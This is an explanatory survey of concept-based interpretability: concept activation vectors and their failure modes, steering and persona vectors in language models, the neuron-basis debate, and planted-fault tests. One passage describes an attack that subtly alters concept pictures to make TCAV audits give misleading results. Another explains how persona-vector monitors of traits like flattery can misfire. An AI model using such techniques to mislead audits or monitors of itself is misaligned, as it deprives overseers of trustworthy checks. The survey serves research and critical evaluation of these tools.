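### A network for skin cancer

Nicolson and colleagues then applied these checks to skin cancer, following an earlier study of the disease. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma and built vectors for 12 clinical concepts that experts had labelled, such as regular and irregular vascular structures. They added three possible confounders: rulers, dark corners and dark borders.

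With random pictures as negative examples, the classifiers for the clinical concepts were only 50% to 65% accurate, and guessing would achieve 50%. The researchers therefore tried pictures in which the experts had marked the feature as absent. This raised accuracy to between 60% and 75% but also changed the meaning of the vectors. The vector for regular vascular structures was now most similar to the vector for irregular ones, although one would expect the two to point in different directions. Their cosine similarity was 0.11, while the vector for regular structures had zero or negative similarity with every other concept. This pattern was absent when the negative examples were random pictures.

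The researchers suspect that the shared negative examples caused the similarity. That is plausible, because a classifier can separate irregular vessels from no vessels by detecting vessels of any kind. Its vector then encodes little about irregularity. Training on irregular against regular examples, as Kim and colleagues did for their relative vectors, would test the distinction more directly.

The TCAV scores did not reveal the problem. They were consistent across layers for many of the clinical concepts, and irregular features had high scores for the malignant class, as a dermatologist would expect. The scores were also similar with either set of negative examples, even though some of the classifiers were barely better than guessing. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set of clinical vectors gives meaningful scores.

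The classifiers for the confounders were 80% to 90% accurate, but their scores were hard to interpret too. Rulers had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in another, although the two layers' classifiers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point. The vector for dark borders depended mostly on the top of the image. Flipping the example pictures at random made the classifiers more accurate but only slightly reduced this bias.

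Nicolson and colleagues recommend building vectors for several layers, checking whether related concepts have the expected similarities, and plotting the spatial norms. They also warn that a high score may come from an entangled concept. These checks can expose a bad vector, as they did here, but a vector that passes them may still have the wrong label.

### Classifier direction and concept direction

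Even a perfectly accurate classifier can give a misleading vector. Suppose a layer has two units with activations

$$a_1 = c + n, \qquad a_2 = n,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and $n$ is unrelated variation that averages zero, such as differences in lighting.

| Concept | $n$ | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_1 - a_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Present | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
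| Absent | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Absent | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

A threshold on $a_1 - a_2$ separates the first two pictures from the last two, but no threshold on $a_1$ alone does. The best classifier therefore has weights proportional to $(1, -1)$, and scaling them to length 1 gives the vector $(0.71, -0.71)$.

Now suppose that the logit of some class is $a_2$, so its gradient is $(0, 1)$. The sensitivity is −0.71 for every image and the TCAV score is 0, as if the concept counted strongly against the class. But adding the concept to a picture moves the activations in the direction $(1, 0)$, and the sensitivity along that direction is 0 because this logit doesn't depend on $a_1$. The significance test doesn't catch this error, because nearly every batch of random pictures gives the same wrong vector.

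The classifier gives $a_2$ a negative weight only to cancel the unrelated variation in $a_1$. This is useful for detecting the concept, but TCAV treats the weight as part of the concept. Researchers in neuroimaging had already described the problem for linear models of brain data. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, show that it affects concept activation vectors and propose a remedy. Instead of predicting the concept label $t$ from the activation $a$, they predict the activation from the label:

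$$v = \frac{\text{cov}(a, t)}{\text{var}(t)}.$$

If $t$ is 1 for concept pictures and 0 for the others, this pattern-based vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations. Wenkmann and Garreau found this simple method the most stable. In the example, it gives the correct vector, $(1, 0) - (0, 0) = (1, 0)$.

Pahde and colleagues tested the method on concepts whose true direction they could measure. They inserted timestamps into photographs of skin, brightened X-rays of hands, and changed the body parts of artificial birds, then recorded how each change moved the activations. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, the pattern-based vectors were closer to the measured direction than the classifier's vectors. As expected, the classifier's vectors were better at separating pictures with the concept from those without it.

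The bird images also allowed a test of TCAV. One body part defined each class and the other parts were random, so an accurate network had to use the defining part, and that part's TCAV score should have been far from 0.5. The scores were as far from 0.5 as possible in all three networks tested with pattern-based vectors, but fell short in two of them with classifier vectors. However, scores of 0 and 1 are equally far from 0.5, so this measure doesn't show whether the direction of the influence was right.

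Pahde and colleagues also used the vectors to repair networks that relied on an artefact, by training them further with a penalty on sensitivity along the artefact's vector. For a ResNet-18 that relied on timestamps, accuracy on pictures with a timestamp rose from 54% to 73% with the pattern-based vector and to at most 60% with the others. But accuracy on clean pictures fell from 84% to 76%. For a ResNet-18 trained on the X-rays, three of the four classifier vectors gave higher accuracy on brightened images than the pattern-based one.

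### Correlated concepts

A pattern-based vector still includes anything that tends to accompany the concept. Suppose that in the two-unit example the concept pictures are also brighter, so $n$ averages 0.5 for them and 0 for the others. The difference between the averages is then $(1.5, 0.5)$, and the sensitivity along the unit vector in that direction is about 0.32. The classifier can still separate the pictures with $(1, -1)$, which gives a sensitivity of −0.71. The concept therefore seems to support the class under the first method and count against it under the second, although it has no effect on the class.

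Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, found this kind of overlap in photographs of celebrities, where the vectors for "beard" and "necktie" were similar because both often appear in pictures of men. They adjust all the vectors together and add the penalty

$$\alpha \, \| C C^\top - I \|^2,$$

where each row of $C$ is one vector, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. It is zero when the vectors have length 1 and are all perpendicular. If $\alpha$ is too large, the result is likely to be a set of perpendicular directions with little connection to the concepts. With suitable settings, the vectors became almost perpendicular and separated the concepts nearly as well as before.

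Erogullari and colleagues use this separation as a proxy for whether a vector points in the right direction, but Pahde and colleagues had shown that a vector can separate concepts well and still point in the wrong direction. Making the vectors perpendicular also misrepresents the network if it encodes beards and neckties in overlapping directions.

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) analyses all the concepts together. The method finds the combination of concepts and the combination of units that vary together most strongly, removes the variation they account for, and repeats. If several concepts could account for the same variation, the method attributes it to the one that contributes most. It also includes the class label as a candidate, so it should attribute little to a concept that merely accompanies the class. The result is the share of a layer's variation that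 belongs to each concept and the share that none of them explains.

To test ICON, Rane and colleagues trained a skin-cancer network without any pictures containing a certain artefact, the outline of a microscope lens. They then audited it with pictures in which the artefact appeared more and more often with melanoma. Importance scores based on classifier vectors and pattern-based vectors stayed high throughout, although the network could not have learned to rely on the artefact. ICON gave the artefact a share of less than 1% in the last two layers. When they trained other networks with the artefact in up to 90% of melanoma pictures, ICON detected it, and its share in the final output rose to 43%.

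An application to brain scans gives some independent support. A network distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60% accuracy, and ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex. After the network was retrained on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, its accuracy fell to 53%, close to chance.

If a network uses two correlated concepts, ICON can make the weaker one look less important than it is, because it gives their shared variation to the stronger one. Like concept activation vectors, ICON only detects concepts that the layer encodes linearly, so a large unexplained share can mean either that a concept is missing from the list or that the network encodes a listed concept nonlinearly.

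### The choice of concept pictures

Two people who test the same concept on the same network can get different vectors if they use different probe datasets. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) compared vectors from two public collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal, for a network that classified scenes such as bedrooms and corn fields. For 32 concepts that classifiers could learn reasonably well from both collections, the average cosine similarity between the two vectors was about 0.08. It was 0.27 for "ceiling" and slightly negative for "rock".

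Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the mismatch comes from differences between the probe datasets. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the pictures in Pascal and 0.5% of those in ADE20k. Some of the mismatch may also come from the classifiers, which can cancel unrelated variation in different ways. Comparing vectors from two halves of the same dataset would help separate these causes. Either way, a user can't assume that a result from one probe dataset will hold for another. The researchers recommend choosing pictures similar to the network's training data, though few suitable datasets have concept labels.

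They also question whether networks recognise some of these concepts well enough to use them. They trained linear classifiers to recognise concepts from a network's features and scored them by average precision, adjusted for how common each concept was. The median was 7.6% for concepts, against 37.5% for the scenes they were meant to explain. One explanation of "bathroom", for example, used toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs and screen doors, all of which were harder to recognise than bathrooms. If a network recognises bathrooms better than toilets, it probably doesn't identify a bathroom by first finding a toilet.

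Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. Their evidence is suggestive, but the comparison is uneven because the scene network had adjusted all its layers to recognise scenes, while the concept classifiers had to use features trained for other purposes. A network might also combine weak evidence of a toilet, a shower and a bathtub into a confident scene prediction. If a concept is harder to learn than the class, that is therefore a reason to doubt an explanation that uses it, but it doesn't prove the explanation wrong.

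*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) warns that TCAV's reliability depends heavily on the quality, number and variety of the example pictures. It describes the method as still mostly a research tool in computational pathology.

### Altered concept pictures

A user who downloads concept pictures also has to trust their source. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge (2021) changed TCAV results without altering the network or the pictures it classified. They changed each pixel of the concept pictures by at most 8 levels out of 255, which moved the pictures' activations towards the average activation of a different set of pictures. If that set is unrelated to the concept, the vector no longer represents the concept. If it shows a second concept, the vector becomes similar to that concept's vector.

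After such changes, scales seemed much less important for several classes of snake. When the researchers moved pictures of corgis towards a honeycomb texture, corgis seemed important for the class "honeycomb". The effect varied by class and layer, and in one layer the score for green snakes hardly changed. An attacker doesn't always need access to the network under test. Striped pictures altered using one network also made stripes seem unimportant for zebras in two others, including a vision transformer.

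Brown and Kvinge repeated each test with 70 sets of random pictures but kept the same altered concept pictures, so the misleading results persisted. Repeating TCAV with new random pictures therefore doesn't protect against this attack, but repeating it with concept pictures from an independent source might. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) presents another attack on TCAV.

### Concepts without a single direction

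So far, the examples have assumed that a concept corresponds to one direction in a layer. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, point out that a network has no particular reason to arrange its activations this way. Suppose it distinguishes four animals, with these typical activations in its last hidden layer:

| Animal | Activation | Striped? |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger | (1, 1) | Yes |
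| Zebra | (−1, −1) | Yes |
| Lion | (1, −1) | No |
| Cow | (−1, 1) | No |

The network can classify all four animals because a straight line can separate each one from the other three, but no straight line separates the striped animals from the others. A pattern-based vector doesn't help, because both groups have an average activation of $(0, 0)$ and the difference between their averages is zero.

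Crabbé and van der Schaar instead train a classifier with a curved boundary, which can enclose several separate clusters. The concept is a region of activations, and its TCAR score for a class is the share of the class's inputs whose activations fall inside it. Here, "striped" would score 1 for tigers and zebras and 0 for lions and cows. In networks that classify digits, heartbeats and birds, the curved classifiers were substantially more accurate than linear ones, especially in later layers.

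The researchers also compared the scores with the share of each class that shows the concept. On the three datasets, the correlations were 1.00, 0.99 and 0.86 for TCAR and 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV. They take this as evidence that TCAR is more faithful, but a concept can be present in a class without influencing the output. If every photograph of a cow has grass in it and the layer encodes grass, the TCAR score for grass is 1 even if grass doesn't affect whether the network recognises cows. TCAV is meant to measure the effect on the output, so its scores needn't match the share of pictures that contain the concept.

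Concept gradients keep the focus on the output. Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, train a second network $g$ to predict the concept, usually starting from a copy of the original network $f$. At each input, the importance of the concept is

$$\frac{\nabla g \cdot \nabla f}{\| \nabla g \|^2}.$$

This is how fast the output changes as the concept prediction rises, when the input or activation moves in the direction that raises that prediction fastest. That direction can differ between inputs. If $g$ is linear, the result is the same as TCAV's sensitivity apart from scaling.

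Bai and colleagues tested concept gradients on a toy problem in which the output was a weighted sum of two concepts, each a sine wave of one input. Concept gradients estimated the concepts' importance with a mean squared error of 0.0036, compared with 0.035 for concept activation vectors at their best layer. The researchers also ranked 112 bird attributes by importance for each photograph. For an Inception v3 network, concept gradients placed 98% of the attributes present in the photograph in the top 30, and TCAV placed 73%. This measure again counts attributes that are in the photograph, whether or not the network uses them.

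Bai and colleagues also computed the importance of all the attributes jointly, which accounts for their correlations. The share of present attributes in the top 30 fell to 31%, so they prefer to score each attribute separately. Rane and colleagues would object that separate scores also reward attributes that merely co-occur with the ones the network uses.

A more flexible concept model does not solve the problem in the two-unit example either. There, $g = a_1 - a_2$ predicts the concept perfectly, and its gradient is $(1, -1)$. The gradient of the logit is $(0, 1)$, so the concept gradient is −0.5, although the concept has no effect on the logit. To raise $g$ by 1, the calculation adds 0.5 to $a_1$ and subtracts 0.5 from $a_2$, but $a_2$ does not change when the concept appears in a picture.

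## Applying the methods to language models

An image classifier produces one set of scores for each picture. A language model that writes text produces one token, adds it to the text, and runs again on the longer text until it produces a marker that ends the answer. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write the probability of a whole text $s$ as a product,

$$p(s) = \prod_i p(s_i \mid s_{<i}),$$

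where $s_i$ is the $i$-th token and $s_{<i}$ is everything before it.

Each factor is a separate prediction, so each output token has its own saliency map. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 500, the maps contain 624,750 scores in total. Later tokens also depend on earlier parts of the answer. If a model writes out a calculation before giving the total, the map for the total may highlight that working instead of the numbers in the prompt. Some steps never appear in the text. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

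### A tree for one narrow question

A decision tree needs a fixed list of features and a small set of outputs. Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, restricted a language task to meet both requirements. They studied two versions each of BERT and RoBERTa, models that fill in a missing word instead of continuing a text. Every sentence had the form "[blank] was born [period] in [place] and is a [occupation]". Five periods, nine places and eight occupations make 360 sentences. They recorded only whether the model ranked "she" or "he" higher for the blank, and the tree could test for any of the 22 periods, places and occupations.

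Their algorithm, TREPAC, has the model label $m$ randomly drawn sentences and grows a tree from the answers. If the tree gets at most $k$ of them wrong, its fidelity is at least $1-\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that $m \geq k/\epsilon$ and

$$m \geq \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left[\ln\frac{|H|(k+1)\epsilon^{1-k}}{\delta} + k\right] + k.$$

Here $|H|$ is the number of trees the algorithm could choose from. With more trees, a bad one is more likely to fit the sample by luck, so the sample has to be larger. Ozaki and colleagues set $\delta = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$, which gives 90% confidence in a fidelity of at least 80%. For trees with three questions, they use $|H| = 3^{22}$, whose logarithm is about 24.2. The required sample is then $(24.2 + \ln 2)/0.2 \approx 124$ sentences if no errors are allowed, and 277 if ten are allowed.

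Unlike the convergence theorem of Bastani and colleagues, this result limits how much the tree can differ from the model. The limit is loose, though. Each occupation appears in 45 sentences, or 12.5% of the total, so a tree could disagree with the model on every sentence about a nurse and still have more than 80% fidelity. With only 360 sentences, the researchers could have measured fidelity exactly by running the tree and the model on all of them. A guarantee like this is more useful when there are too many inputs to list.

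The trees indicated that all four models associated occupations with gender, as an earlier study of the same models had found. Occupation mattered more than period or place. Among the rules that the researchers read off the trees, "nurse → she" was the most frequent (50%), followed by "he" for industrialists (18%), footballers (16%) and boxers (12%). These figures measure how often a rule appeared, not how strongly a model favours a pronoun. If a model outputs "he" for most occupations, a question about one of the exceptions separates the labels best, so the algorithm tends to choose it.

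No comparable tree summarises a general chatbot. Ozaki and colleagues approximated only part of a model because approximating a whole one could be computationally infeasible. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible ten-token prompts. Questions about single words also have much the same weakness as questions about single pixels, since a user can rephrase a request without reusing any of its main words. "Does the user want legal advice?" would be a better question, but another model would have to answer it, and the reader would have to trust that model too.

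The output is also a problem because two answers can have the same meaning and no sentence in common, so fidelity would be close to zero even for an excellent imitation. A tree is still feasible for a narrow behaviour, such as whether a chatbot refuses requests that follow a template.

### Saliency maps for words

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient has one entry for each of these numbers, so software has to combine the entries into a single score for the token. It can take the length of the gradient, or multiply each entry by the matching number in the embedding and add up the products. If the embedding is $(2, -1)$ and the gradient is $(0.5, 0.8)$, the first method gives 0.94 and the second gives 0.2. The same word can therefore look important or unimportant depending on the method, which the finished map doesn't show.

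The user also has to choose an output to explain. When a model completes "The capital of France is", the logit for "Paris" is one option. The difference between the logits for "Paris" and "Lyon" is often better, for the same reasons as with image classes.

Relevance propagation needs extra rules for transformers, the design behind most language models. Their attention layers compute weighted averages,

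$$\sum_i \alpha_i v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is information from token $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is the attention weight on that token. Both depend on the input, so gradient × input counts each product twice, as it did for $x_1 x_2$. One remedy is to treat the attention weights as constants, so that all the relevance goes to $v$. The total is then correct, but the map leaves out whatever made the model attend to that token in the first place.

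Researchers at Anthropic have used relevance propagation to read a model's intermediate steps. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) introduced the J-lens, a technique for finding the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given point. It averages gradients over many positions in many texts, and some of those gradients are very noisy. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes a new version that uses relevance propagation in the backward pass and computes separate averages for groups of similar activations. This version found intermediate steps more reliably than the original or a version that added only relevance propagation, though the researchers present the result as preliminary. An average over many texts also can't show which words mattered for one particular answer.

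### Attention weights as explanations

Researchers came to doubt attention weights as explanations, although the weights look like a saliency map that the model already computes, with values that are never negative and add up to 1. Simple arithmetic shows the reason for this doubt. Suppose a model puts weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on two words.

| Information from word 1 | Information from word 2 | Output | Output if the weights swap |
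|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 9 |

In the first row, the weights don't affect the output, so a map of them would highlight the first word for no reason. In the second row, the whole output comes from the word with the small weight. In later layers, each position mixes information from many words, so a large weight on a position doesn't necessarily mean that the word written there matters. The weights are also the same whether the user asks about "Paris" or "Lyon", so they can't explain on their own why the model chose one over the other.

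Defenders of attention reply that the actual weights still matter even when other weights would give the same output, because the model computed them and they control how much information passes from each position. This is a fair defence of attention as a description of one step in the calculation. Showing which words the answer depends on requires a different kind of evidence, such as deleting the words and running the model again.

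Deleting single words, like deleting pixels, produces inputs unlike the training data. Chlenski and colleagues deleted whole sentences instead, which leaves more natural text but can't separate the effects of individual words within a sentence.

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested gradient-based scores on large models by using them to detect which texts contained a given concept. Integrated gradients scored 0.426 and gradient × input 0.246, both worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. These results don't show that the methods are unfaithful. A text can contain a concept that has no effect on the output being explained, and a faithful map should give that concept a low score.

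Gradients can also score the units inside a model instead of the words in its input. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use gradients to trace circuits, which are groups of connected neurons that together produce a behaviour. Researchers can then follow a computation through the layers, which they can't do with a saliency map of the prompt.

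### Steering as a causal test

Concept vectors are easier to apply to language models than trees or saliency maps are. The examples are texts with and without a concept, such as baseball. Researchers usually call the pattern-based vector the difference of means, and the linear classifier a linear probe.

A probe that detects baseball accurately shows only that the layer encodes baseball. Steering tests whether the direction affects what the model writes. While the model generates an answer, software replaces each activation $h$ with

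$$h + \alpha v,$$

where $v$ is the concept vector and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If a request for a recipe now produces an answer full of innings and home runs, and a random vector of the same length has no such effect, the direction can cause the model to write about baseball. TCAV also measures an effect on the output, but only for an infinitely small step and a single logit. Steering applies a real change and lets its consequences build up over the whole answer.

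Success does not prove that the model normally uses the direction in this way. A large $\alpha$ can push activations far outside their usual range, where the model may behave differently. To test whether an ordinary answer depends on the direction, one can remove it from the activations and see whether the answer changes.

Wu and colleagues built AxBench to compare methods for detection and steering. They tested 500 concepts on two sizes of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. For steering, another language model gave each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. An answer with ratings of 1, 2 and 2 scores $3/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5$. A single rating of 0 makes the whole score 0, so an answer steered toward baseball scores 0 if it mentions baseball but ignores the request.

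The table also includes sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to express each activation as a combination of a few directions from a very large collection. Researchers then label these directions, called features, by reading the texts that activate them. A detection score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it.

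| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The difference of means and the probe were almost equally good at detection, but the probe was much worse at steering. One would expect this if some of the probe's weights only cancel unrelated variation. In steering, those weights change something unrelated to the concept that may matter to the rest of the network.

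Prompting the model to include the concept scored 0.894, far above all three. Prompting is hard to beat because developers train these models to follow instructions. The result also has little bearing on the use of vectors as explanations, since a successful prompt does not show how the model represents baseball.

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench was unfair to sparse autoencoders because many of the features were poorly labelled. They relabelled the features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions. They labelled a feature "baseball" if it was often active in posts with that tag and seldom in others. To steer, they set the chosen feature to a fixed value and added back the part of the activation that the autoencoder did not reproduce, so that nothing else changed.

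With the new labels, steering in several forums worked nearly as well as LoRA, a light form of further training, but still worse than prompting. Randomly selected features with their original labels did about as badly as in AxBench. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, whereas Wu and colleagues had fixed the concepts in advance. Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the strength for each feature separately. Their result shows that some features steer well, but not that a user who needs a particular concept will find a feature for it.

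Steering is more informative as a test of labels. When the researchers selected features only by how well they matched the tags, ignoring their measured effect on the output, steering worked nearly as well. Features that accompanied a topic therefore usually caused the model to write about it too. Jørgensen and Hansen still consider steering a kind of "controlled damage", more useful for research than in a product.

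### Persona vectors

A direction can also represent a character trait. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors in 2025, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how they work. The method starts from a plain-language description of a trait, such as a tendency to flatter the user. An automatic procedure uses the description to obtain one set of activations that goes with the trait and another that goes with its absence, so nobody has to collect examples by hand. The persona vector is the difference between the averages of the two sets.

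Adding the vector strengthens the trait, and subtracting it suppresses the trait. Developers can subtract it when further training has changed a model's character in ways they didn't intend. They can also monitor the trait by measuring how far the model's activations lie along the vector.

Steering and monitoring need different evidence. If subtracting a flattery vector makes a model's answers less flattering, the direction affects flattery, at least at that strength. For monitoring, the measurement also has to stay low when the trait is absent. If the flattering answers used to compute the vector were also more cheerful, the vector could partly represent cheerfulness, and a monitor based on it would then wrongly flag friendly but honest answers.

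Later work applied the same procedure to the Big Five, a standard set of personality dimensions in psychology. It extracted ten vectors, one for each end of each dimension, and found that adding vectors together could control several traits at once. Using a separate vector for each end avoids assuming, for example, that the direction for introversion is the exact opposite of the one for extraversion.

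### Single neurons or learned directions

All these methods look for directions because researchers had largely given up on interpreting individual neurons. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to seemingly unrelated inputs (Anthropic, 2023). For example, one neuron in the image network Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, which *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines as a network representing more features than it has neurons by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. If this explanation is right, people have to separate the directions before they can interpret anything. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate them.

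In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related ones, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an automated project he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

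Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixtures arise as a neuron's function gradually broadens. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He also warns that the 90% depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one considers a single function.

The dispute is mainly about that second choice. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both have. This may be right, but an abstract enough description can connect almost any two things. The summary also cites two critics. Chris Potts of Stanford, a co-author of AxBench, called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings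 are understood.

A description is more convincing if it predicts something new. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents describe neurons in another Qwen model, then tested the descriptions. Given a description, a second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy, since a description as vague as "place names" would often pick out the passages for a neuron that responds to Colorado. In a harder test, replacing a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

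Tigges and colleagues also found that most activations have little effect on the model's predictions. Setting the weakest 92.2% to zero on each run raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. But the model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, and the 92.2% figure excludes one subnetwork that is always on. inneratom-ai (2026) calculated in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that including this subnetwork raises the share of active neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%.

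The same post measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within a 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. At one second per neuron, a person would need 79 hours to review the neurons for one token in the largest model. Even if every neuron had a clear description, someone would still have to work out how the neurons combine. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that nobody knows whether the techniques apply to models with unpublished architectures.

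In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) study what neurons contribute to the output instead of what activates them. Each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the running total that passes through the model. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B pushes the output towards "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic because these inputs are unrelated, but it makes the same contribution in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

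This finding is compatible with the older observation that a neuron can be active in many unrelated contexts. It also doesn't mean that each fact has its own neuron, because Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Most of those neurons did represent concepts related to the fact.

Evidence from other comparisons is mixed. Arora and colleagues found that neurons describe a language model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. But *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) found that in AlexNet, an early image network, the directions of greatest variation gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons did. That result may not apply to newer designs, since Cammarata attributes the untidiness of early networks partly to their architecture.

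If single neurons are readable, a user could pick one that already represents a concept instead of collecting examples to learn a vector. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested this on open models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. The vectors that neurons add to the running total steered the models about as well as vectors from trained methods. As detectors of harmful text, the chosen neurons generally beat searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Learning a direction is therefore still worthwhile for detection when a user has labelled examples, but it may be unnecessary for steering.

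## Whether these explanations help people find a model's faults

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical engineer who receives a trained network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays and has to decide whether it is fit for use. The engineer doesn't know that the network relies on a tag that one hospital prints on its images.

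### One hospital tag, four explanations

| Explanation | What it could show | What the engineer must do first |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | A question near the top, "is there a tag?" | Make the tag one of the tree's features |
| Decision set | A rule, "if there is a tag, then arthritis" | Make the tag one of the features in the rules |
| Saliency map | A bright patch over the tag | Look at the map for "arthritis" on an image with a tag |
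| Concept activation vector | A high TCAV score for "tag" | Collect pictures with and without tags |

Suppose a network that diagnoses patients from medical images relies on a tag that one hospital puts on its images. A tree or decision set built on raw pixels would be unreadable, so the engineer checking the network has to choose the features. If she lists only clinical features, the tree or decision set will use those that correlate with the tag, such as age if that hospital treats older patients. TCAV, the method that uses concept activation vectors, likewise tests only the concepts she supplies. Of the four methods, only the saliency map could show her the tag before she has thought of it.

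Someone who already suspects that a network diagnoses arthritis from a tag on the X-ray hardly needs an explanation. She can paste the tag onto X-rays that the network considers healthy and count how many change to "arthritis". Adebayo and colleagues checked their own test networks this way. They counted a network as relying on a cue if adding it changed the network's answer for more than 85% of such images, and as normal if no cue changed the answer for more than 10%. An explanation is therefore most useful for debugging when it leads people to suspect the cue in the first place.

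There is little evidence on whether decision trees and decision sets help people find a neural network's faults. The student studies of decision sets tested only how well people read the rules, and in the bail study misleading rules led most students to trust a biased model. Researchers have tested saliency maps and TCAV more directly.

### Faults that saliency maps exposed

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) uses LRP maps to compare a neural network with an older type of model, a Fisher vector classifier, on photographs from the public PASCAL VOC collection. The two recognised horses about equally well, with average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older model. But the network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's maps highlighted the lower left corner, where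 about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag. When the researchers added the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, the older model's output changed from "car" to "horse".

The network had a different fault, which the researchers missed when they looked through its maps for all 20 classes. They found it by grouping similar maps automatically, so that a person could review a few groups instead of thousands of maps. One group of aeroplane maps highlighted the borders of the image. The network needed square inputs, so the researchers had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edge. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to use. Changing the padding strongly affected its output.

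Researchers can plant a fault in a network and measure how often a saliency map points to it. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, trained a small network to tell cats from cars, using 300 pictures of each. For a second network, every car in the training data had a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in the top left corner. The second network was 98.0% accurate on test pictures with the square and 63.0% accurate on pictures without it. The first network was 83.5% accurate with the square and 86.5% without it. A developer who tested only on pictures from the same source as the training data would have seen only the 98.0% and preferred the faulty network.

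Birchfield then counted how often the highest point of each map fell inside the marker's 25 pixels.

| Network | Test pictures | Gradient | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the marker | With marker | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with the marker | With marker | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with the marker | Clean | 56% | 92% |

The last row is the most interesting because Grad-CAM highlighted the corner in nine pictures out of ten, even though there was nothing unusual there. That should make even someone who had never seen the marker suspicious. The network may have treated an ordinary corner as evidence for "cat". Birchfield attributes Grad-CAM's advantage to its averaging of gradients over a whole channel, which smooths out noise in single pixels.

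This classroom demonstration comes from lecture notes written largely by an AI model, and it uses one small network and one very conspicuous marker in a fixed place. It has no row for the first network on clean pictures, though the zeros in the first row make it unlikely that the corner is always bright. The test counted peaks in a region Birchfield had chosen in advance, so it doesn't show whether a person would have drawn the right conclusion.

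### Planted faults and human testers

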